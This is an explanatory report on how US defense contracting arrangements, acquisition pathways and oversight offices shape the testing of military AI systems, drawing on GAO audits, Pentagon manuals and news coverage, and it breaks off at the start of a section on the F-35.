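# How defense procurement structures shape the testing and assurance of military AI

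## How the US military buys systems and tests AI

Defense procurement is how a military chooses, pays for and accepts its equipment and software. In the United States the buyer is the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025 and commonly known as the Pentagon. The AI it buys includes software that recognizes targets in sensor images, autonomy software for uncrewed aircraft and vehicles, and general-purpose language models from commercial laboratories. Before troops rely on such a system, someone has to provide assurance, meaning confidence justified by evidence that the system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Much of that evidence comes from tests, which require money, time and access to the system. The terms of the purchase can determine all three before testing begins.

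### Instrument, pathway and financing

Discussions of military buying often run together the contract instrument, the acquisition pathway and the financing of the company.

The contract instrument is the legal form of the deal. Under a cost-plus contract, the government reimburses the company's allowable costs and adds a fee. Under a fixed-price contract, the company accepts a set price and pays for any overrun on the agreed work. Both normally follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's standard purchasing rules. An other transaction agreement (OTA) is exempt from those rules, so the two sides negotiate its terms from scratch. The Pentagon committed more than $18 billion through OTAs in fiscal year 2024, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

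The acquisition pathway is the set of reviews, deadlines and documents that a program follows. The major capability pathway takes complex weapons through a series of formal decisions called milestones. The middle tier of acquisition, for prototyping or fielding within five years, has fewer reviews, and there are separate pathways for urgent needs and for software. GAO notes that pathways "are separate from the contracting approach", and contracting officers may generally pair any pathway with any instrument whose conditions they can meet. In March 2025, however, the Secretary of Defense made OTAs the default for the software pathway.

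Defense companies differ in whose money pays for development. Traditional primes, the large established companies that hold the main weapons contracts, typically develop weapons at government expense. A venture-backed company raises money from private investors, builds a product and then offers it to the military. The participation of a "nontraditional defense contractor" can qualify a project for an OTA, but this legal category is a poor indicator of how a company finances development. GAO lists Microsoft in that category, with $1.7 billion in OTA obligations over fiscal years 2021 to 2024. Lockheed Martin, a traditional prime, had $3.1 billion over the same period, and three other traditional contractors were among the ten largest OTA vendors.

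The Army's Maneuver Short Range Air Defense Increment 3 program, which is meant to replace the Stinger missile with a longer-range interceptor, shows how freely the three combine. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the Army pays the contractors, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, their costs plus a fixed fee under other transaction authority (OTA), and it runs the program on the middle-tier pathway. One agreement can be both cost-plus and an OTA because "cost-plus" describes how the companies earn their money and "OTA" describes which rules govern the deal. Other middle-tier programs use different combinations. The Army is buying prototypes of its XM30 infantry vehicle at a fixed price, while developing additional software for it on the software pathway. For the Mid-Range Capability, a ground-based missile launcher, it uses both an OTA and standard contracts with Lockheed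 Martin.

These combinations make it hard to tell which arrangement caused a problem. One of the two interceptor contractors did not report periodic cost and software data, and the program office rated some critical technologies as less mature than the contractors had. GAO does not attribute either fact to OTAs, cost-plus pricing or fast pathways, though a critic of any of the three could cite either one. For the difference in ratings, program officials suggested only that the contractors may have interpreted the maturity scale less strictly.

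### Kinds of test and where they fall

The major capability pathway has the fullest sequence of tests. Milestone A begins work to mature the technology, Milestone B begins engineering development, and Milestone C begins production, first at a low rate and later at the full rate. The table below shows where developmental, operational and live-fire testing fall in this sequence, based on GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) and the *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense.

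| Activity | Who does it | What it examines | Usual place on the timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental testing | The company and the government | Whether the design meets its requirements, and what faults need fixing | Mostly between Milestones B and C |
| Operational testing | The government | Whether typical users can carry out missions in realistic conditions | Early assessments before Milestone C; the main test on early production units, before full-rate production |
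| Live-fire testing | The government | Whether the system survives attack, or destroys what it hits | Before full-rate production |
| Red-teaming | Authorized people acting as an adversary | How someone could make the system fail | Any stage, including after fielding |
| Post-deployment monitoring | Users, the program office or the company | Performance, faults and changes in actual use | After fielding |

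Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a system against its written requirements, from validation, which checks whether it does the job its users need. The Defense Science Board equates developmental testing with verification and operational testing with validation. Years can pass between the two. If an adversary changes its weapons after the Pentagon has written the requirements, a system that meets them can still perform poorly in the field. Congress therefore defined operational testing as a field test under realistic conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users".

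Live-fire testing began with munitions. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), from the Pentagon's independent test office, extends it to attacks on an AI system's data and model, such as poisoning (corrupting the data) and evasion (crafting inputs that fool the model). The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, so it does not cover the language models that the Pentagon now buys.

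Faster pathways leave less time for this sequence. For example, the Army plans to finish an operational assessment of the two competing interceptors in the last quarter of fiscal year 2027, choose one, and start production two quarters later.

### What AI changes

In conventional software, programmers write the decision logic, and a tester can trace a requirement to the lines of code that carry it out. A machine-learning model gets its logic from patterns in training data. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, or adjustable numbers, and a language model may have billions, and these generally have no straightforward interpretation. Testers cannot check them line by line against a specification, so they have to run the model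 on sample inputs and judge the outputs.

Sampling works well for aircraft because their behavior mostly changes smoothly between test points. Where it changes abruptly, as it does near the speed of sound, testers can use physics to predict the change. For most machine learning, no theory predicts where abrupt changes will occur. A tiny change in input can flip the output, and failures can be scattered throughout the normal operating range instead of concentrated at its edges. Standard test designs estimate performance between the tested points, so they tend to make such a system look more predictable than it is. The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and looking for the worst cases through red-teaming in which each result guides the next attempt.

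Most AI models are deterministic and do not learn in the field, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Air Force. But their inputs vary because of sensor noise, lost data and weather, and theory gives little help in predicting how a model will respond.

A good test score predicts performance in the field only to the extent that the test resembled the field. The Department of Defense manual addresses this by separating data into four sets. Developers train the model on one set, tune it on a second, and share a third with the testers. The testers keep the fourth from the developers. It has no items in common with the other sets and must include conditions that the training data lacked. Testers can also measure how closely their data resemble the training data and the expected battlefield. The comparison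 with the battlefield is only as good as their knowledge of it, which for a future war is partly guesswork.

Testing also covers the person using the system. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave an example in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had built a dogfighting program that handily beat a human pilot in simulation. Developers then put it in a real aircraft with a test pilot aboard who could switch it off. Many of the novel maneuvers that had excited the developers in simulation led the test pilots to switch it off. Wallin gave no count of the flights, so the example does not show how common the problem was. CNAS (2025) cautions more generally that technical measures of a model may not correlate directly with operational performance.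 A decision aid that is right 95 percent of the time can still do harm if its users cannot tell when it is wrong. The manual therefore has testers examine whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it does something else.

Frequent updates also make AI harder to test. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said at the same event that older command software received upgrades in blocks every couple of years, which left time for every stage of testing. He said AI updates may come "in hours and days, not months and years". The National Academies heard repeatedly that performance can change significantly with each update. Retraining a model calls for regression testing, in which testers rerun earlier tests to see whether anything has become worse.

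The Defense Science Board judged existing test processes generally adequate for software that recognizes major combat vehicles, because those vehicles and the sensors change slowly. But systems that counter improvised bombs may need new versions within days or hours, and some electronic warfare systems must adapt faster than a person can react.

The Pentagon's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 calls for vendors of general-purpose models to be able to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. It makes this "a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition," as quoted in Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). The memorandum also orders a "wartime approach" to removing "blockers" in several areas, including test and evaluation, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for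 contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

### How many trials are enough

Simple arithmetic shows how much test evidence an update invalidates. Let r be a system's reliability, the probability that it succeeds on any one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is r^n.

Suppose testers want to show that reliability is at least 95%, and have seen n trials without a failure. If the true figure were below 95%, a run that clean would have had a probability of less than 0.95^n. They choose n large enough to bring this down to 5%:

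r^n ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(r)

With r = 0.95, the right-hand side is 58.4, so they need 59 trials. With r = 0.99 it is 298.1, so they need 299, and with r = 0.999 they need 2,995. Cutting the tolerable failure rate to a tenth takes about ten times as many trials.

The 95% confidence means that a system that falls short of the target would pass the test less than one time in twenty. A system that passes does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being good enough. Even a system with a true reliability of 99.9% has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. If testers decide beforehand to allow one failure, they need 93 trials instead of 59, or 473 instead of 299.

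All these numbers depend on the assumptions that the trials are independent, that they represent the mix of conditions in the field, that testers recognize failures, and that the system stays the same throughout. AI makes each assumption harder to satisfy. Three hundred consecutive frames from one drone flight are closer to a single trial than to 300 independent ones. Trials that include no snow don't show how the system performs in snow. Even a perfectly representative sample measures only average performance. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, errors in many machine-learning systems follow no predictable statistical distribution, so 299 trials without a failure don't establish a limit on how badly the system could perform in one particular situation. An enemy who finds the 1% of cases in which the system fails will exploit them deliberately.

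If the developer replaces the model after 150 of 299 planned trials, only the remaining 149 test the version that troops will use. Even if neither version fails a trial, solving r^149 = 0.05 gives r = 0.980, so the testers can support 98% reliability with 95% confidence instead of 99%. The failure rate they cannot rule out has doubled. Their confidence in 99% reliability has dropped from 95% to about 78%, and restoring it takes another 150 trials without a failure, for 449 in all. In the shorter plan of 59 trials, an update after 30 leaves 29, enough to support only 90% reliability.

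Testers could pool the two halves if they knew that the new version was at least as reliable as the old one, but that is what they are trying to find out. Rerunning the old cases is a useful check for lost abilities, but it is weaker evidence than fresh trials if the developer has tuned the model to those cases. This is one reason to withhold a test set.

How hard it is to restart testing depends on what each trial involves. Running a model on 299 stored images is quick, and the main expense is collecting and labeling new ones. By contrast, the Army's interceptor program expects to expend 240 missiles in testing, and it is testing two competing designs. If all 240 missiles instead flew as independent trials of a single unchanging design, and none failed, the Army could claim 98.8% reliability at 95% confidence.

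### Four questions for each arrangement

Repeating a test costs money, and who pays depends on the arrangement. Under a cost-plus contract, the government reimburses the extra trials as an allowable cost. Under a fixed-price contract, the company pays for trials that are part of the agreed work, and the government must negotiate for any beyond it. A venture-backed company that tests its product before a sale uses its investors' money.

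The power to require a test is separate from the responsibility to fund it. The buyer can require a test in the agreement, and so can the rules of an acquisition pathway. For major programs, the independent test office must also approve the plans for operational testing. But GAO notes that in November 2025 the Secretary of Defense directed the department to reduce test oversight.

The Department of Defense manual makes program managers responsible for getting testers access to training data and technical specifications. It also has testers help shape contracts so that they can obtain the model's trained parameters. Without such access, testers can count successes and failures, but they cannot tell whether their test cases resemble the training data, so they cannot judge how far to trust the count.

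Bad test results do not always stop a system from being fielded. The Navy's infrared search and track pod, a sensor for its F/A-18 fighters, entered full-rate production in June 2025 although independent testers from both the Pentagon and the Navy had found it neither operationally effective nor suitable, according to GAO. Those findings did not bind the officials who approved production. The program office disputed how the testers had judged effectiveness, maintained that the pod met all its key performance requirements, and cited better reliability in deployed units. The Navy's own testers still recommended that the service keep introducing the pod.

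## Who can require an independent test

An independent test does not bind the officials who approve production, as the case of the Navy's infrared pod showed, but it puts on record a finding that the weapon's sponsors did not write. The Pentagon's independent test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, has the most power to require such a test. According to a letter from members of the armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), Congress created the office in 1983 after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun, failed tests. The director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress, so lawmakers can learn of a fault even if the service buying the weapon does not want them to.

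### Major programs and the oversight list

The office's strongest powers apply to major defense acquisition programs, a legal category that depends mainly on cost. Under Title 10 of the US Code, a major weapons program cannot go beyond low-rate production until it has completed an initial operational test. The director must first approve the test plan in writing, including its planned funding. Afterwards the director must report to the Secretary and Congress on whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon proved effective and suitable for combat. The contractor's employees may take part only in roles they would have in wartime. A program manager who is short of time or money therefore cannot shrink the test without the director's approval or have the contractor run it.

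The law also lets the director choose to designate programs outside that category for oversight, and the office keeps a list of all the programs it oversees, major or not. A listed program must send its operational test plans to the office for approval. An unlisted program may still be tested by its service's own operational test agency. These agencies are separate from the offices that manage weapons programs, but they are part of the service that wants the weapon.

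Cost is a poor measure of how much an AI system needs an independent test. If a new target-recognition model is part of a fighter aircraft program, the office can examine it during the fighter's test. The same model bought separately for far less could fall below the threshold, although its mistakes would matter just as much.

The fast pathways widen this gap. Military Times (2026) reported that middle-tier programs fall outside the office's formal mandate. In 2019 Congress decided that programs on the software pathway would not count as major, even if their costs passed the threshold. The office oversees either kind of program only if the director chooses to list it. In June 2026 GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require some oversight of middle-tier programs and others outside the major category, such as classified ones.

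### What the 2024 manual requires

The Department of Defense manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoDM 5000.101, took effect on December 9, 2024. It applies to every acquisition pathway, to programs under special secrecy rules, and to unusual programs such as missile defense. The type of contract does not change the test procedures if the purchase is on one of the pathways. For example, a company that sells a prototype through an other transaction agreement (OTA) faces the same procedures as a prime contractor on a cost-plus contract.

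The larger gap is that the manual excludes generative AI, and a single product can combine generative AI with models the manual covers. Suppose a command system uses a supervised model to find vehicles in images and a language model to summarize the results for an officer. The manual requires testers to consider the models' combined output, but its procedures would fit only the supervised model. It does tell testers to plan for hallucinations, a familiar fault of language models in which the output is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

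For the systems it covers, the manual requires the program's test strategy to include data cards, which describe where the data came from and how developers processed them, and model cards, which describe what each model can do, where it is weak and how it scored. The strategy must also explain how testers will assess safety and evaluate people and AI working together, and how the program will spot changes that call for more testing. The detailed test plans must state how often the developer retrains the model and which tests follow each retraining.

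The tests must cover the model as part of the complete weapon or decision aid, partly because engineers may compress a model to fit a drone's small computer, and compression can change its answers. Testers must also evaluate the consequences of the system's errors. For tests of the model by itself, the manual lists options but does not prescribe what the tests must include.

It also does not set a number of trials. The operational test agencies define adequate testing, guided by a risk assessment and by measures such as how varied the test data are. They therefore judge whether a system needs 59 failure-free trials or 299, and the independent test office reviews that judgment only for programs on its list.

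Testers are supposed to seek access through the contract, including to the developer's computing environment, training methods and safety documentation. But the manual binds officials, not companies, so if the signed contract leaves out the trained model, the program manager has to negotiate for access to it or do without.

Enforcement also depends on a program's rank. The Pentagon's acquisition chief decides the milestones for some systems and enforces the manual for those. For the rest, the heads of the services and agencies carry out the procedures through their own acquisition executives. The manual requires only listed programs to get the test director's approval to depart from the procedures.

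The test office wrote all this for what was then the Defense Acquisition System. Military Times reported that in November 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth renamed it the Warfighting Acquisition System and announced that new "portfolio acquisition executives" would replace the officials who had overseen groups of programs. The overhaul changes who manages a program but does not by itself change the manual's test procedures.

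### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, applies to weapons based on what they can do, not what they cost. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). A cheap drone can therefore need approval from top Pentagon officials, while an expensive decision aid that recommends targets does not, as long as a person decides whether to fire.

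The department introduced the policy in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revision clarified which weapons need additional senior reviews before formal development and again before fielding, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The research chief joins them for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. Unlike the test director, these officials can stop a weapon. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) said the directive's procedures ensure that weapons function as intended, stay within geographic limits and allow for termination.

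The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need," as Breaking Defense reported. Congress has since required the Secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any waiver. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, each notice must describe the weapon and give the reason for the waiver and its duration. The notice comes after the decision, so it lets Congress object but does not delay fielding.

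Outsiders cannot tell how often the review has constrained anyone. Around the time of the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense quoted a Pentagon statement that no weapon had yet had to undergo it. The outlet said this could mean either that no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality, or that the department had waived the review for those that did. Over several months in 2023, DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon how it was carrying out the revised process. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still called the department "largely unforthcoming" about the process.

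*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that President Donald Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, on June 5, 2026, giving the Secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordering annual reviews after that. The memorandum's stated aim is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force.

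*Defining Autonomy* argues for a wider definition that would treat the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Some software that now counts as a decision aid could then need a senior review. The 90 days ended on September 3, 2026. The requirements described here come from the 2023 version, and a revision could change any of them.

### The order to shrink the test office

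On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the independent test office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hampered the rapid deployment of weapons, as Military Times reported. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. The order also ended all contractor support within seven days, although the office could request some of it again after 60 days.

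Accounts of the cut range from about half to about three quarters because they start from different counts. Military Times reported 94 people working in the office, 82 civilians and 12 military. Going from 94 to the 46 that Hegseth allowed is a cut of 51%. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* counted only civilian positions. The office had authority for 126 of these and had filled 106. Going from 126 to 30 is a cut of 76%, but 20 of the lost positions were already vacant. The two outlets also disagree on how many civilians worked there, 82 or 106, and neither explains the difference.

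The office sent six rounds of layoff notices between June and October 2025, before a stopgap spending law halted layoffs across the government in November. By September, the office had regained some positions and reached 45, according to Military Times. GAO's breakdown by unit also adds up to 45 for January 2026, but the recovery was uneven. The land warfare unit had 19 positions before the order, 4 just after it and 5 in January. The cyber assessment program went from 10 to 5 and then back up to 9.

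The reorganization abolished two directorates, including the one for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, whose remit was closer to AI than most. The test office also lost its senior civilian deputies, who ranked roughly with two-star generals, and mid-level staff added the deputies' duties to their own. Rank matters when a tester has to tell a general that a favored weapon needs another trial. Warren's office quoted GAO's finding that the deputies' standing had influenced how seriously the services took the test office.

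Congress responded in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 by requiring the Secretary to request enough money each year for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. Lawmakers also wanted a report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected testing, but the office had not submitted it by May 2026.

### GAO's audit of June 2026

GAO examined the reorganization between January and June 2026. Its auditors compared staffing data from before and after the order and interviewed officials in the test office, the Deputy Secretary's office and the department's personnel service. They reviewed documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses, the nonprofit research center that had supplied the contractor support. This method can show what happened to the office's capacity, but not whether any particular weapon turned out worse.

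The oversight list held between 237 and 266 programs from fiscal year 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal year 2025, a drop of 35%. Some programs left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, so the layoffs do not account for the whole drop. The office removed others because it decided it no longer needed to oversee them. That last reason is the hardest to interpret, because an understaffed office has a motive to find oversight unnecessary.

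Even with a shorter list, the office had more work per person. It went from about two programs per authorized civilian position (265 programs and 126 positions) to nearly four (173 programs and 45 positions). These ratios are rough because some positions are administrative and the counts come from different months, but the office's action officers, who assess individual weapons, also told GAO that they had more programs to cover, some in fields they did not know. Military Times reported that electronic warfare was one of those fields.

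Congress provided $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand coverage of middle-tier efforts, but in February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110. Action officers worried that the services could choose the middle-tier pathway to avoid operational and live-fire tests that the law would otherwise require. GAO reported this concern but did not say that any service had done so, and a service can have other reasons to choose a fast pathway.

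The loss of contractors caused a more immediate problem. The Institute for Defense Analyses managed the department's raw test data, and when its contract work stopped, action officers had trouble getting at those data for about two months, which shows that a legal right to see test results doesn't guarantee access to them. The officers also lost some of the secure rooms where they worked on classified programs.

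Action officers warned GAO that the cuts made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. The officers had lost colleagues and gained work, so they had reason to stress the damage, but they were also best placed to see which checks they no longer made. Military Times pointed out that GAO's audit did not identify any fielded system with an undetected problem, but this is weak reassurance because fewer evaluations would mean fewer chances to document one.

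GAO also reported that the changes had streamlined some processes. It made no formal recommendations, but it raised two questions for Congress besides the one about middle-tier programs: whether the director has enough authority over the office's staffing, and whether the department needs its own repository for test data. In June 2026 the test office was still analyzing its workload.

### What the Responsible AI Division can compel

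The Pentagon also has an office devoted to the trustworthiness of AI, the Responsible AI Division. It is part of the organization under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), who is in charge of AI policy across the department. The division's task is to speed up the adoption of AI by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report to Congress.

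The division's powers are mostly advisory. The CDAO's organization issues policy and guidance, which the services and defense agencies carry out with staff they find themselves. Under the testing manual, the CDAO issues test methods and best practices for AI, but the manual does not assign the CDAO the duty of approving a program's operational test plan. The division therefore cannot hold up fielding until a program manager runs the kind of test it recommends.

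The division that gives this advice had filled three of its ten authorized positions in February 2026. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April. These efforts include tools, processes and resources as well as tests, so the figure does not show what share of the Pentagon's AI systems lacked testing. The department agreed with GAO that it should address the staffing shortage. But CDAO officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news site's account of the GAO report.

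The council through which the division coordinates with the services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Staff from four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The council is meeting again but still has no charter setting out who does what or how often it meets.

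GAO also surveyed ten services and agencies about one AI project each. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or taken steps to do so. The Air Force complained that companies disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models, an access problem that the testing manual addresses through contracts. The ten projects are not a representative sample of the 378 that the department had reported by February 2026, and GAO did not treat them as one.

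In August 2025 the division's parent, the CDAO, moved lower in the Pentagon hierarchy. It had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary and now reports to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The department justified the move as a way to drive AI adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The DoD Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, had already found that two of the documents defining the CDAO's authority were still drafts in June 2024, which left other offices unsure of its role.

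### Whether central testers are redundant

Hegseth wants less central oversight because he argues that it duplicates the work of the services' own test teams and slows acquisition. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in his November 2025 speech. On this view, a late weapon is also dangerous, because troops must fight with an older one while they wait. The argument has some merit for AI, because a model can be out of date before a long test ends.

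GAO partly supported complaints about slow testing. In December 2025 it found that the Pentagon's policies for the major capability and middle-tier pathways largely lacked practices that help companies develop products quickly, such as involving testers early. But its remedy of bringing testers in sooner takes more of their time at the start of a program.

Critics reply that the services are judging weapons they want to buy, and that Congress created the office because such judgments had failed. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging." Warren and colleagues wrote that by May 2026 the department had provided no analysis to justify the cuts. They asked who had produced the $300 million estimate and how the department had accounted for the services' cuts to their own test capabilities. If the office and the services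 are both losing test capacity, the services' testers cannot easily take over the work the office drops.

Speed and independent testing need not conflict as much as the dispute suggests. The AI manual that director Douglas Schmidt approved in December 2024 calls for testing to keep pace with model development. Testers are to automate what they can and use data from both the company's trials and the government's. This approach needs specialists, and the manual requires each program's test team to include experts in AI or autonomy. But automated tests can quickly repeat a developer's blind spots if nobody independent chooses the test cases.

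The central office's value depends on how often it catches faults that a service's testers missed, and on how long programs have to wait for it. The Navy's pod lends some support to the charge that the office is redundant, since the Pentagon's testers and the Navy's reached the same verdict. A fair judgment would need many such comparisons. The office's annual reports were the main public source for them, but Warren and colleagues say all the unclassified editions had disappeared from its website by July 31, 2026.

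## Cost-plus contracts with large prime contractors

The operational testing that Congress requires best suits costly weapons that traditional prime contractors develop over many years, largely at government expense. These programs normally have a test budget, a formal test plan and independent testers, but the most realistic tests often come after the government has committed to production. Cost-plus contracts explain only part of this pattern. Slow acquisition pathways and rigid requirements also contribute, and both can accompany other kinds of contract.

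### What extra testing does to the fee

Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the two sides agree on the fee at the start, and it stays the same whether the work costs more or less than expected. Under a cost-plus-incentive-fee contract, the fee depends on the cost. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *16.405-1 Cost-plus-incentive-fee contracts* requires a target cost, a target fee, a minimum and maximum fee, and a formula for adjusting the fee. In its simplest form, the formula is:

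fee = target fee + contractor's share × (target cost − actual cost)

The fee cannot go below the minimum or above the maximum.

Suppose the target cost is $100 million, the target fee is $8 million and the contractor's share is 20%. If the contractor spends an extra $5 million on testing, the work costs $105 million and the incentive fee is 8 + 0.2 × (100 − 105), or $7 million. The testing has cost the contractor $1 million and the government $4 million. With a fixed fee, the contractor would still earn $8 million, and the government would pay for all the testing. With a fixed price of $108 million, the contractor would pay for all of it, and its profit would fall from $8 million to $3 million.

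Testing can also save money by revealing a fault while it is cheap to fix. The last column below shows the total cost falling to $90 million if the extra tests prevent $15 million of rework under the same contract.

| Contract | Profit at the target cost | Profit after $5 million of extra testing | Profit if the testing also avoids $15 million of rework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus-fixed-fee | $8 million | $8 million | $8 million |
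| Cost-plus-incentive-fee | $8 million | $7 million | $10 million |
| Fixed price | $8 million | $3 million | $18 million |

A fixed fee makes the company financially indifferent to testing, while a fixed price gives it the strongest incentive to skip useless tests and run useful ones. But the company gains from a useful test only if it would otherwise have had to pay for the rework. If the fault would have surfaced after delivery and the government would have paid for repairs under a later contract, the company pays for the test and gains nothing from it.

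The limits on the fee also affect how much testing costs the company. If the minimum fee in the example were $4 million, the company would reach it at an overrun of $20 million, and further testing would cost it nothing. The Federal Acquisition Regulation requires a contract with a high maximum fee to have a low minimum, which can be zero or, in rare cases, negative.

An incentive contract can reward good performance only if it also includes an incentive or constraint on cost. The Pentagon's guidance for contracting officers, DFARS *PGI 216.405-1 Cost-plus-incentive-fee contracts*, suggests that a first development contract might tie more of the fee to performance than to cost, and that a formula based mainly on controlling costs may be appropriate for later development and test contracts. A company could therefore be under the most pressure to economize when its tests are becoming more realistic.

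### Tests the government adds

The company in the example loses $1 million because it chose to exceed its target cost. If the government instead orders a test outside the agreed work, the two sides normally renegotiate the terms. A $5 million test would raise the target cost to $105 million, and if the company spent that amount, it would earn its full $8 million fee, or more if the parties also raised the fee. Under a fixed-price contract, the price would rise by at least $5 million.

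In either case the company has little financial reason to resist an added test. The program manager has to pay for it from the same budget as hardware, spare parts and other tests. Cost-plus terms make tests easier to add because the government already pays for the work as it proceeds. This suits an AI model whose developers cannot predict how many rounds of retraining and testing it will need.

A company with a cost-plus contract must document its costs to get them reimbursed, so government auditors can check what it spent on testing. Officials also need the test plans and results to judge whether the tests were any good, because cost records do not show this. A large program has more of these plans and results than a small purchase. For example, the independent test office required the F-35 fighter program to add a section to its test plan for a future software version, listing the new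 capabilities and the operational tests they needed. The office wanted to make sure the program had planned and budgeted for those tests.

### Twelve years from start to delivery

GAO's 2026 assessment covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programs, with planned investments of more than $2.4 trillion. The programs use several kinds of contract, so the assessment cannot isolate the effect of cost-plus pricing, but it shows how long large primes' programs take. The average major program is now expected to take just over 12 years from its start to its first usable capability. An average program that delivers in 2026 would have started around 2014, about a decade before the Pentagon issued its manual on testing AI.

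GAO attributes much of the slowness to fixing requirements before design begins, which also risks producing weapons that are obsolete on delivery. The Air Force's OCX program, which was developing control software for GPS satellites, had taken more than 13 years and $7 billion when the service's acquisition chief recommended canceling it in late 2025. GAO had warned in 2019 that the program was not acting on user feedback and had a growing list of unresolved problems. Of 48 programs GAO examined for good development practices, 45 collected user feedback or planned to, but only 13 had or planned formal agreements to keep users involved.

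The Air Force's new radar for the B-52 bomber illustrates the risks of late testing. Boeing is the prime contractor, on a cost-plus-incentive-fee contract. The Air Force defined the requirements before development began. After unit costs rose more than 15% above the estimate, it decided not to have Boeing integrate five of the 25 planned radar capabilities. It still plans to decide on production with very little developmental flight testing complete, and to run two key cybersecurity tests after production starts. Program officials consider this a reasonable balance of risks because some fighters already use the radar, but they see a moderate risk of having too little time to fix software problems found in flight.

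If a test fails after production has begun, engineers may have to alter the production line and refit finished aircraft, as well as change the design and test it again. The units waiting for the aircraft also get them later. Officials who would have welcomed a failed test before production therefore have a reason to explain it away.

Delays can leave engineers less time to test a system and act on the results, even if the delivery date does not move. Over the past year, GAO found two programs that had formally postponed their first usable capability by more than 12 months. Eight others had delayed steps leading up to it, such as operational testing or the full-rate production decision.

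The military can also order aircraft before testing is finished when the contract is fixed-price. Boeing is developing the T-7 training jet largely at a fixed price, and the Air Force decided to start production in April 2026. Most of the developmental testing will not be finished until April 2028, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to 'struggle' with key weapons development timelines*.

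Few of these programs have cheap ways to repeat tests. Only four of the 48 had started testing, or planned to test, a complete digital prototype in a simulated operating environment. At least 30 had tested, or planned to test, a physical prototype in realistic conditions. Physical tests generally provide better evidence of how hardware will behave, but they are harder to repeat.

The government can also pay for development without getting the technical data it needs. On the E-7A, a radar surveillance aircraft that Boeing is adapting under a mix of cost-plus and fixed-price terms, the Air Force decided against a digital twin, a virtual copy that receives data from the real aircraft. Officials told GAO that a twin would have been costly because the aircraft and its radar are existing products with complicated data rights. The government generally gets broad rights to data from work it fully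 funds, and narrower rights to what a company developed with its own money. Either way, it must still order delivery of the data. If a prime builds an AI model partly from its earlier work, the government could similarly end up paying for tests of a model it cannot inspect.

### The F-35's late tests and unstable software

Lockheed Martin's F-35 is relevant to military AI because it shows how hard it is to verify that a frequently updated system still works, although its software is complex conventional software rather than machine learning. It is also only partly an example of cost-plus buying, since the government reimbursed the cost of developing the aircraft but has bought most of the finished jets under fixed-price contracts.

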